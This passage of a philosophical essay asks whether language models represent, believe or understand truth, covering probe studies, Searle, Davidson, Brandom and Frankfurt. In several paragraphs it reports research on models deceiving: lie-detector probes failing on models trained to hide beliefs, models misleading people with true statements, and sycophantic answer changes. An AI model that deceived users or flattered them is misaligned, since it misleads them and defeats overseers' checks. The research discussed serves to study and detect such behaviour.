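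Garg applied this test to four well-known studies, whose probes had seemed to show that language models represent truth, geography, the Othello board, and their users' demographics. Garg based the floor on the wording of the input. Some of the claims held up, but in other cases the wording accounted for most of the probe's success.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared fourteen small models from six families. It found the truth direction without labels, using pairs of nearly identical sentences, one true and one false. The models had similar internal arrangements, and this didn't seem to be because some had learned from the same larger model.

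### When does an internal state count as a belief?

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about truth, but this alone doesn't make the activation a belief. A thermometer contains information about the temperature without believing that the air is cold. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

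*Accuracy* means that the state should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but we wouldn't assume the same about monetary policy. Models do well on this condition for simple facts, where many probes are almost perfect. However, researchers can test accuracy only on statements they can label with confidence. They would have to leave out sentences like "France is hexagonal", an example from Levinstein and Herrmann, so the experiments provide little evidence about the ambiguous cases that troubled Austin.

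*Coherence* means that the state should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. If a model represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Early results on negation were very poor, but larger models have done better. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on three topics.

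*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects. The evidence is mixed, since a probe trained on sums can work on cities while a probe trained on two cities fails on five. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this condition is partly for our convenience. A representation could still count as uniform if truth appeared in different layers for different kinds of statement, as long as researchers could predict which layer to read. A model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way might have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

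Lying is a harder test of whether models represent truth uniformly. *Did You Lie?*, a study described on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 models. When researchers instructed the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which they verified by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both probes did much worse on these models. The probes may have detected signs that a model was following an instruction to lie, rather than a mismatch between its answer and its belief.

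Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that uses only true statements. The brother who wants the ice to himself could mislead his sister by telling her, truthfully, that someone fell through it last winter. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

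*Use* means that the model should rely on the state when it works out what to say. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose predictions about share prices are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts and still buys the wrong shares. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that play no part in the model's own decisions.

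Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true or false, pushing its activation along the supposed truth direction, and checking whether the answer changed. Bao and colleagues, who ran no such tests, describe the effect as strong. The effect is better evidence of belief than any probe score, but the model only had to label statements. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at decisions too. If researchers push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that uses this belief should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

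By these standards, there is a reasonable case that capable models have something like beliefs about simple facts, such as which country Paris is in. The case is much weaker for statements that require several steps of reasoning, and the evidence on use is still too narrow to settle either question.

### Truth or what people commonly say?

Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Language models learn from what people write, and people mostly write that Paris is in France. The labels can make the two harder to tell apart. One statement in Azaria and Mitchell's data lists the five human senses and is labelled true, although scientists often recognise more. A probe that detected common opinion would be marked correct on that statement.

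To separate truth from common opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ:

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | A day on Venus is longer than its year. |
| False | You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. | Paris is in Japan. |

Most statements in the usual datasets belong in the top left and bottom right boxes, where a probe for truth and a probe for common opinion give the same answers. Researchers could train a probe on those two boxes and test it on the other two. A probe that detects truth should classify the statement about Venus as true and the one about the Great Wall as false, while a probe that detects common opinion should do the opposite.

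Many websites correct the myth about the Great Wall, so a model could pass this test by representing what careful writers say rather than what is true. Researchers could avoid this by training a small model on text about an invented world. Most documents might state that a certain lake is frozen in March, while tables of daily measurements scattered through the text show that it is not frozen. No document would point out the mistake. If the model represented "The lake is frozen in March" as false, it would have had to work this out from the measurements.

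A model that failed this test might still have beliefs, because it could believe whatever the majority believes, as people often do. To find out whether it distinguishes what is true from what people say, researchers could look for a separate direction in its activations for each and then change one at a time. Pushing an activation along the truth direction should change the model's answer to "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" but not its answer to "Do most people think you can?" Pushing it along the other direction should change only the second answer. If either push changed both answers equally, the supposed truth direction would not be specific to truth.

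Arithmetic offers another way to separate truth from familiarity, since few people have ever written down that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. A probe that worked on such statements could hardly be relying on how often people say them. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes did poorly on these statements, which fits the suspicion that the models mainly represent familiar claims. It also fits the simpler explanation that small models can't do the sums without writing out the steps. To decide between these explanations, researchers could test whether a probe trained on facts about cities also works on three-step sums, using a model that reliably judges such sums without writing out the steps.

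## Does telling true from false amount to understanding truth?

Even if a probe could one day separate true statements from false ones on every subject, and the model used the same information to answer, some philosophers would still deny that it understood truth. Their reasons range from the claim that its words mean nothing to the claim that it has no concept of being mistaken.

### The Chinese room

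In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a stack of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a story and some questions, also in Chinese. In one story a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are about a hamburger, or even that they are answers. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

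The example also works for judgements of truth. If people passed in statements and the rulebook told Searle which of two characters to return, one meaning "true" and the other "false", he could be right every time without knowing which was which.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But this assumes that the man must understand whatever the system in his head understands. If someone asked the system about itself in Chinese, it might say that it grew up in Shanghai and speaks no English, while Searle is an American who speaks English. Its answers don't express his beliefs, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system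 fails to understand it.

Searle's example also relies on our intuitions about what a man with a rulebook could do. A small model such as Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 16 billion arithmetical steps for each token. At one step per second, Searle would need about 500 years to produce a single token, and few people have reliable intuitions about such a long process. He could reply that more steps of the same kind add nothing new, but the same could be said of neurons in a brain, since no single neuron understands anything.

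The *robot reply* is to connect the computer to cameras and mechanical arms. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and he wouldn't know that some of them came from a hamburger. This again looks for understanding in the man. His better point was that anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. But this concession does little to weaken the case for machine understanding now that engineers routinely connect language models to cameras.

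### Can meaning come from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more narrowly in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because meaning connects words to something outside language. Someone who knows no Chinese would have a similar problem with only a Chinese dictionary, since each definition leads to more Chinese words.

In their example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice on building one, or says a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered coconuts, sticks or bears. Today's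 chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they were trained on much more text than two islanders' small talk.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which a network learned from sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The network never saw the states, but its activations came to record how probable each one was.

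Another reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first hears of Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to him while knowing nothing true about him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could do the same, since its training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things.

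This reply relies on Saul Kripke's theory of names, which requires someone who picks up a name from others to intend to use it as they do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. It isn't clear that a model can have this intention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys several answers. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the condition and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Both accounts have more trouble when a model makes up a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters.

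Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of related ideas, and that text contains a lot of evidence about that network. They deny that meaning has to start with reference, since "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists.

Conceptual roles may not settle enough, however. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern as the word "and", although it may represent nothing more than voltages:

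| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 stands for "true", a table whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1 is the table for "and". If 1 stands for "false", the same table is the one for "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false. The pattern alone doesn't determine which value means "true". Something outside the pattern has to determine that, such as the fact that people who read "The pond is frozen" on a chatbot's screen treat it as a claim and may walk out onto the ice.

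Only a few such connections may be needed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1. After seeing examples only of northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could label southerly and westerly ones. It had apparently learned from text how the four directions relate, so connecting some of them to the grid was enough to connect the rest.

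### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers what he calls a semi-formal proof that language models understand nothing. He treats a language as a one-to-one matching between a set of concepts and a set of words. People learn the concepts, the words and the matching, whereas a language model learns only how probable each word is in each context. His thought experiment has four steps:

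1. Imagine two communities in such different worlds that they share no concepts.
2. They could still have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words.
3. The probabilities of their words could also be the same, and since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, so could the words themselves.
4. A model trained on one community's text therefore can't tell which world its words are about, so for the model they are about neither.

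Suppose two villages both write "In nolo the rusk is pim." In one village this means "In winter the pond is frozen", and in the other it means "On Sunday the shop is closed." If the villagers write nothing else, a reader can't tell from the text which meaning is intended.

The argument becomes harder to defend when the villagers write more. If the first village writes that nolo lasts three months and the second that nolo comes every seven days, the texts differ. For the texts to match, the second world needs something that behaves just as winter does. Both villages also need number words that follow the rules of arithmetic, and it is hard to see what could follow all those rules without being numbers. If nothing could, the villages share some concepts, which step 1 rules out. Nissani defends step 3 with the slogan "what exists, is possible", meaning that since one community has these probabilities,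 another could too. Yet he also says that the probabilities partly result from the concepts and their relations, so replacing every concept may make the same probabilities impossible.

Step 4 is weak even if the first three hold. In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but people on Earth were still talking about water, because water was what they had been drinking and swimming in. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the first village's text uses "rusk" for ponds, whether or not it could rule out that the word means shops.

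Nissani could answer that this gives the model's words a reference but not the model any understanding. Even then, his proof would cover only systems that learn from text alone. A camera pointed at the pond would show which village the text came from, and if Patel and Pavlick's results carry over, the model might then work out many of the other words.

### Does a speaker have to mean something?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack the intentions that give words their meaning. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false. If they are right, "bat" means what she intended, even though her listeners naturally take it the other way. If a chatbot produces the sentence without any intention, nothing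 determines which kind of bat it is about, so the output is neither true nor false. On this view, a chatbot that seems to tell truths is like an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence.

They say a speaker has an implicit intention, even without conscious planning, if one concept rather than another leads her to say the word, as the concept of the animal leads Sita to say "bat". They argue that a language model can't meet even this standard, partly because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whatever the word means.

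That is true only when the word first enters the model. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) use the same word to explain how the model then processes it. The numbers for "bat" may at first combine features of sport and of animals, but if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, later layers can remove the animal features. So when a model writes about a bat in a cave, it may do so because of a state specific to the animal, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention.

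Hattiangadi and Schoubye's fallback argument is that any list of numbers, including the later ones, can be interpreted in endless ways. But so can the electrical activity in Sita's brain. To explain why that activity is about bats, they appeal to internal states that correspond systematically to things in the world. Researchers can look for such states in a model.

### Being able to be wrong

A state can be true or false only if it can misrepresent something. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly passes, but sometimes when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers therefore appeal to function. If the state evolved because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and when a bee triggers it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

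Training can supply functions too, though predicting the next token seems to give a model's states the function of tracking text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can change this if people reward accurate answers. Training then favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, so those states acquire the function of representing the facts. On this view, a text-only model could represent the world, and giving a model a camera doesn't guarantee that it will.

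Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. It also did equally well on the quarter of possible games that the researchers had left out of its training. Later work suggested that it uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to predict moves from the state of the board.

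Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs, because a belief should also guide action in pursuit of a goal. Coding agents now make plans, test their programs and try again when something fails, which looks much like acting on beliefs. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts afresh, and a slightly different prompt can change a model's behaviour completely. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and leave the question open.

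Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that asking simply whether a model understands is too crude. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.
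- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. Some small networks learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first they memorise the sums in their training data and fail on new ones. Much later, they switch to a general method that places the numbers on a circle. (One researcher discovered this kind of delayed improvement after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.)

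A single model can use all of these alongside crude shortcuts, so it may understand bridges in one sense and not in another. Beckmann and Queloz don't discuss where understanding truth would fit, but their scheme suggests that a reliable truth direction would belong at the lowest level, because it would unite truths about cities with truths about sums. At the highest level, a model would also connect truth with evidence, error and correction, so it would know what it takes for a belief to turn out wrong as well as which statements are true.

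### Davidson on belief and truth

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that no creature has beliefs at all unless it grasps that they could be false. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is actually so. This is the concept of objective truth.
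3. A creature can acquire this concept only by communicating with others about a world they share.
4. So only creatures that communicate in this way have beliefs.

Davidson often used surprise to support this. A splash may startle a duck, but it surprised the child who dropped the stone, which means she realised that one of her beliefs was false. She could do that only because she could think about her belief and compare it with what happened in the pond.

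Step 3 depends on what Davidson called triangulation. Suppose a small child says "pond" whenever she faces one. Her word might be about the pond, the light reaching her eyes or the signals in her nerves, since they all occur together. Her father also reacts to ponds, and he notices that she says the word when he sees one. Different light reaches each of them, but it comes from the same pond, so it makes sense to take the pond as what she is talking about. If she then says "pond" in front of a flooded car park and he disagrees, they can discover that one of them is wrong about what is in front of them. According to Davidson, a creature with nobody to disagree with would react to flooded car parks as it does to ponds, and nothing would make this a mistake.

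Philosophers who explain error by function reject that last claim. They think a frog's state can be mistaken because evolution gave it a function, even if there is no other frog. Davidson could reply that this lets us call the frog wrong, but the frog still has no concept of being wrong, which understanding truth requires.

Many people find step 1 too demanding. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children come to understand other people's beliefs between the ages of four and six, but a two-year-old who looks for her ball under the sofa seems to believe it is there. If step 1 is false, toddlers, dogs and perhaps language models can have beliefs without the concept of truth. That would strengthen the case that models have beliefs, but models would still need the concept to understand truth.

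Davidson agreed with part of the argument from the limits of formalisation, but his view doesn't support it. In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* (1996), he argued that nobody can define truth in terms of anything more basic. But he thought people acquire the concept by talking to each other about things, not from a definition. A machine that acquired it the same way wouldn't need a definition either.

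### Does a machine know that it was wrong?

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) denies that language models have any concept of truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. The paper argues that a model isn't even a bullshitter, because bullshitters understand the standard they ignore. Its proposed remedy is to build representations of simple propositions into models. That might make them more accurate, but a database can label each entry "true" or "false" without grasping that an entry could be wrong.

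False-belief tests are more relevant, because they require separating what a person believes from what is true. In the classic version, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the test-taker must say where the character will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tests as six-year-olds do. In another study, it scored about 10 percentage points below people.

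Tomer Ullman showed that success on such tests could be shallow. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should think it contains chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that she would be fooled. Other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out that she could see through the bag, so the difficulty may have been in working out what she could see rather than what she would believe. The models tested were from 2022 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

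The tests concern other people's mistakes, whereas the child recognised her own. Suppose a chatbot says that the pond is frozen, then checks a camera and withdraws the claim. This might show that it knows it was wrong, or only that it repeats whatever it read last. Different versions of the case would help to separate these possibilities:

| What the camera shows | A system that repeats its latest input | A system that grasps its mistake |
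|---|---|---|
| Open water, at the time of the claim | "The pond is not frozen." | "I was wrong." |
| Open water, three weeks after the claim | "The pond is not frozen." | "It may have melted since." |
| Open water on a different pond | "The pond is not frozen." | "This doesn't tell us about our pond." |

A chatbot that consistently gave the answers in the last column, even in unfamiliar cases, would be distinguishing errors from changes in the world, and good evidence from bad. This would be hard to explain unless the chatbot keeps track of the difference between what it said and what was true. Sycophantic chatbots fail a similar test, because they change their answers when a user merely expresses doubt.

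The chatbot's correction may not last. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a conversation doesn't change the numbers set in training, so tomorrow the chatbot may again say that the pond is frozen. But they reply that it does revise its answers within the conversation, and that people also forget what they learn.

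Davidson's step 3 also requires a shared world. A website gives the chatbot only more of what other people have said. A camera is better, because the chatbot and a user beside the pond could then react to the same ice and to each other, and either could show that the other was wrong. This at least approximates Davidson's triangle. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he objected that an interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell whether the words are connected to anything. The camera and the user would partly meet that objection.

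So Davidson would not say a machine understands truth just because it can correct an answer from a source. He might if it made corrections selectively, about something other speakers can also see. How the machine learned its words would probably matter to him too. Most of its training came from conversations in which it took no part, and readers of Davidson could disagree about whether that is enough.

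### Answering for a claim

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes assertion as a public commitment. A person who says that a pond is frozen commits herself to what follows from it, such as that ducks can't swim on it. She also becomes responsible for giving reasons if someone challenges her. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but it doesn't thereby commit itself to their being coloured. In Brandom's account, calling someone else's claim true means taking on the same commitment, so anything that can't take on commitments can't call a claim true.

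Chatbots can usually say what follows from a claim, offer reasons for it and withdraw it when the reasons fail, but it is less clear that they can be responsible for it. When a friend gives bad advice, we can remind her of it next week and trust her less in future. A chatbot without lasting memory has no record of what it told us, and another copy may be telling someone else the opposite.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, which in Brandom's terms means that the company held the commitment to what the chatbot said.

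This could change even if the underlying model stayed the same. Developers could give a system a lasting identity, a public record of its claims and a duty to correct them. Brandom's requirement concerns a speaker's standing among other speakers, so whether the system met it would depend partly on whether people chose to treat the system as answerable. Someone who thinks a commitment must also matter to the speaker who makes it would not find these changes sufficient.

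### Peirce and the community of inquirers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from what a speaker intends. In *Peirce and Generative AI*, Legg contrasts this kind of approach with C. S. Peirce's, in which the meaning of a sign depends on how a community continues to use it. She imagines naming a new species of bright pink beetle. The name becomes a genuine sign only when other people use it for similar beetles, and later discoveries can change what it means. For example, "atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists kept the word after they learned that atoms could be split.

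On this view, a chatbot's words aren't meaningless just because it lacks a private intention. Legg thinks language models improve on early AI programs because they learn from how people use words, whereas the engineers of those programs tried to fix the meaning of every symbol beforehand. But she thinks models still have too few signs that point directly at particular objects, as a finger does, or as a yellow glow in the sky points to a bushfire. In her view, they also lack the discipline of logic, which lets her beetle researchers conclude that an insect that is pink all over isn't green.

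Engineers have begun to supply both. A camera feed points to a particular pond, and a proof checker such as Lean enforces logic on any output it is given. Legg might reply that these are add-ons, and that the model's own associations between words remain unconstrained.

Peirce thought that truth is what inquiry would eventually settle on. If so, understanding truth involves treating one's present answer as something that later inquirers, including people not yet born, could overturn. A chatbot can say that its answers might be overturned, but it would show that it understood this by looking for the observation most likely to prove an answer wrong and by leaving a record that others could use to correct it.

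### What do experts believe?

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the room in Searle's example doesn't understand Chinese, and about 18% towards the view that it does. Language technology researchers were more evenly divided about models. When Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 of them in 2022 whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Both surveys are older than ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what experts think of today's systems.

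For *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Constanza Fierro and colleagues surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on definitions of knowledge and on whether language models can know things. The answers are connected, because someone who thinks knowledge is just true belief may accept good evidence from probes, while someone who thinks it requires intellectual virtues, such as carefulness, will want a different kind of evidence.

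Researchers could settle some disputes about understanding by experiment, but others would remain even if everyone agreed about how the machine works and what it does.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a model represent the two meanings of "bat" differently? | Examining its activations |
| Does it use its representation of truth when it decides what to do? | Altering that representation and watching its decisions |
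| Can it tell its own mistake from a change in the world? | Tests like the ones with the camera |
| Can words refer to things their user has never encountered? | A theory of reference |
| Does having beliefs require the concept of truth? | A decision about what counts as a belief |
| Must whoever understands a claim also answer for it? | A decision about what "understand" requires |

Some positions, such as Davidson's, depend on both kinds of question. Experiments could show whether a chatbot distinguishes what it said from what was true, but not whether that is enough for it to have a belief. Searle's position depends almost entirely on the second kind, because he would give the same verdict on any program, however well it performed.

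Deciding what "understand" requires can still have practical consequences. Suppose two people watch a chatbot check the camera and correct itself whenever it should. One says it understands truth, and the other says it doesn't because it can't answer for what it says. They expect the same behaviour from it tomorrow, but may disagree about whether a council should let it decide alone when the pond is safe for skating.

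## Must a truth-seeker need or care about truth?

A chatbot that corrected all its mistakes about the pond would still have nothing to lose by making another, because it can't fall through the ice. According to the argument from need, the chatbot therefore can't seek truth, since truth is a human need and only a being that needs truth can seek it. Writers who defend the claim that truth is a human need mean different things by "need", and some of those meanings give little reason to think that seeking truth requires needing it.

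### What kind of need is it?

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* begins with the claim that all people by nature desire to know. His evidence is that we enjoy using our senses, especially sight, even when we aren't going to do anything with what we see. Cherubin's *Notes on Aristotle's Metaphysics A1-2* gives "desire understanding" as another reading. This reading fits the rest of the chapter, where Aristotle ranks people who know why something happens above those who know only that it does.

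This desire is biological in the sense that it belongs to human nature, but people can survive without satisfying it. Aristotle thought philosophy began in wonder, after people had secured nearly all the necessities of life, and that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. He says every other science is more necessary than the one he is looking for, though none is better.

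The French philosopher Simone Weil had a stricter idea of need. In *The Need for Roots*, which she wrote in London in 1943, she lists needs of the soul that she considers as vital as food. She says people who can't satisfy them fall into something like a vegetative existence. The Forward's *How Simone Weil taught us to confront a world poisoned with lies* points out that truth comes last of the fourteen, but Weil calls it more sacred than any other.

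Weil held that a need has a limit, as hunger for bread does, whereas a miser's desire for gold does not. Curiosity has no obvious limit, so it would fail this test, but she describes a narrower need for protection against falsehood. She was thinking of people who work eight hours a day, read in the evenings and have to trust their books because they can't go to a big library to check the sources. She proposed special courts that would condemn avoidable errors in print and could send repeat offenders to prison. Her insistence that this would not affect public liberty seems implausible.

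The need for truth that Weil describes is spiritual, although she thought it belonged to life on earth. It is a need to receive truth, so someone else can meet it, just as a farmer meets the need for bread. A reliable chatbot would greatly help a worker with no library. Weil might reply that only people who love truth can satisfy a nation's need for it, but she says this when explaining how to keep the judges in her courts impartial. She treats love of truth as a safeguard of their impartiality, and something else might protect it too.

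The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that no human society can do without valuing truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*. In *Why Philosophy Needs History*, Williams names two virtues that go with valuing truth: accuracy, which covers the qualities involved in getting one's beliefs right, and sincerity, which is involved in expressing them honestly.

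According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Truth and Truthfulness* centres on a fictional story about a simple society. People in different places see different things, so they all benefit from sharing what they know. A child beside a pond can tell her brother about the ice, and he can warn her about a storm he sees from a hill. But each of them would also benefit from letting others do the looking, and sometimes from lying. If people were accurate and sincere only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on them the rest of the time. The arrangement works only if they value truth for its own sake. Queloz (2018) describes this as a defence of truth's intrinsic value by way of its instrumental value.

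Williams comes closest to supplying the missing premise, because he gives a reason why inquiry might depend on caring about truth. His reason is that inquirers get tired of looking and can gain by lying. This doesn't apply to a thermometer, which adds to what people know without valuing anything. Language models are a harder case, because developers who reward them for pleasing people give them something like a reason to mislead.

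### "Computers don't give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was discussing how people understand stories. To see why a character is ashamed, readers draw on their sense of who they are and what they could lose, and Haugeland thought a program had nothing similar to draw on.

In later essays, Haugeland connected caring with objectivity. Suppose a physicist gets a result that her theory rules out. She has to find a mistake in the experiment or change the theory. Haugeland thought that only someone who insists on resolving such conflicts can make claims about the world at all.

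Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built on this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do *reckoning*, and contrasted it with *judgement*, which requires a commitment to the world itself rather than to one's representation of it. A satnav is reckoning when it directs a car over a bridge that collapsed last night. A driver who sees the gap and brakes is using judgement, because she knows that the road matters rather than the map. Smith thought the methods of his time would improve reckoning but not produce judgement, though he didn't claim that no machine could ever have judgement.

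Pope Leo XIV made a broader claim in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). Kravcenko's *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination* quotes a passage saying that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not understand what they produce, and lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which human beings grow in wisdom". The encyclical also contrasts errors in an algorithm with errors in a person's life. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a loan, for instance, its developers can correct it in an afternoon, but the borrower may spend ten years paying and be changed by the experience. Kravcenko thinks the encyclical makes sensible observations about AI but expects the quoted passage to age badly.

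The encyclical may be right that machines can't grow in wisdom, but establishing facts doesn't require wisdom, and plenty of people do it well without being wise. Haugeland and Smith pose a more direct challenge, because they say what caring does for an inquirer. It makes her try to resolve contradictions, and when she finds a gap in a road that her map shows as unbroken, it makes her trust the road over the map. Researchers can test whether a system does these things, even if they can't test whether it cares.

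### Bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* also describes a speaker who doesn't care about truth. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes about them. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a bullshitter may do neither, but he always misrepresents what he is up to. Frankfurt's example is an orator who declares on the Fourth of July that God guided America's founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and doesn't care whether his claim is true, though it might be.

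Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), apply this to chatbots. They argue that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth and are designed to produce text that looks as if it could be true. A chatbot works in the same way whether its output is true or false, so calling its falsehoods "hallucinations" misleadingly suggests that its perception has failed. They distinguish *hard* bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They think chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

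*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. The objection has some merit. A thermometer has no more concern for truth than ChatGPT does, yet nobody calls its readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. "Indifferent to truth" can therefore mean having no concern for truth, or producing output that doesn't depend on what is true. A thermometer is indifferent in the second sense only if it is broken, though it always is in the first.

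### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a way to measure something close to the second sense, namely how far a model's claims depend on its own beliefs. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, *p*. Then they record whether it tells the user that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). The *Bullshit Index* is

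1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a guide thinks that four ponds have a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% chance of being frozen. These are four ways he might describe them to skaters:

| What he says about the four ponds | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, frozen, open, open | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Open, open, frozen, frozen | −0.99 | 0.01 |
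| Frozen, frozen, frozen, open | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Frozen, open, frozen, open | 0.14 | 0.86 |

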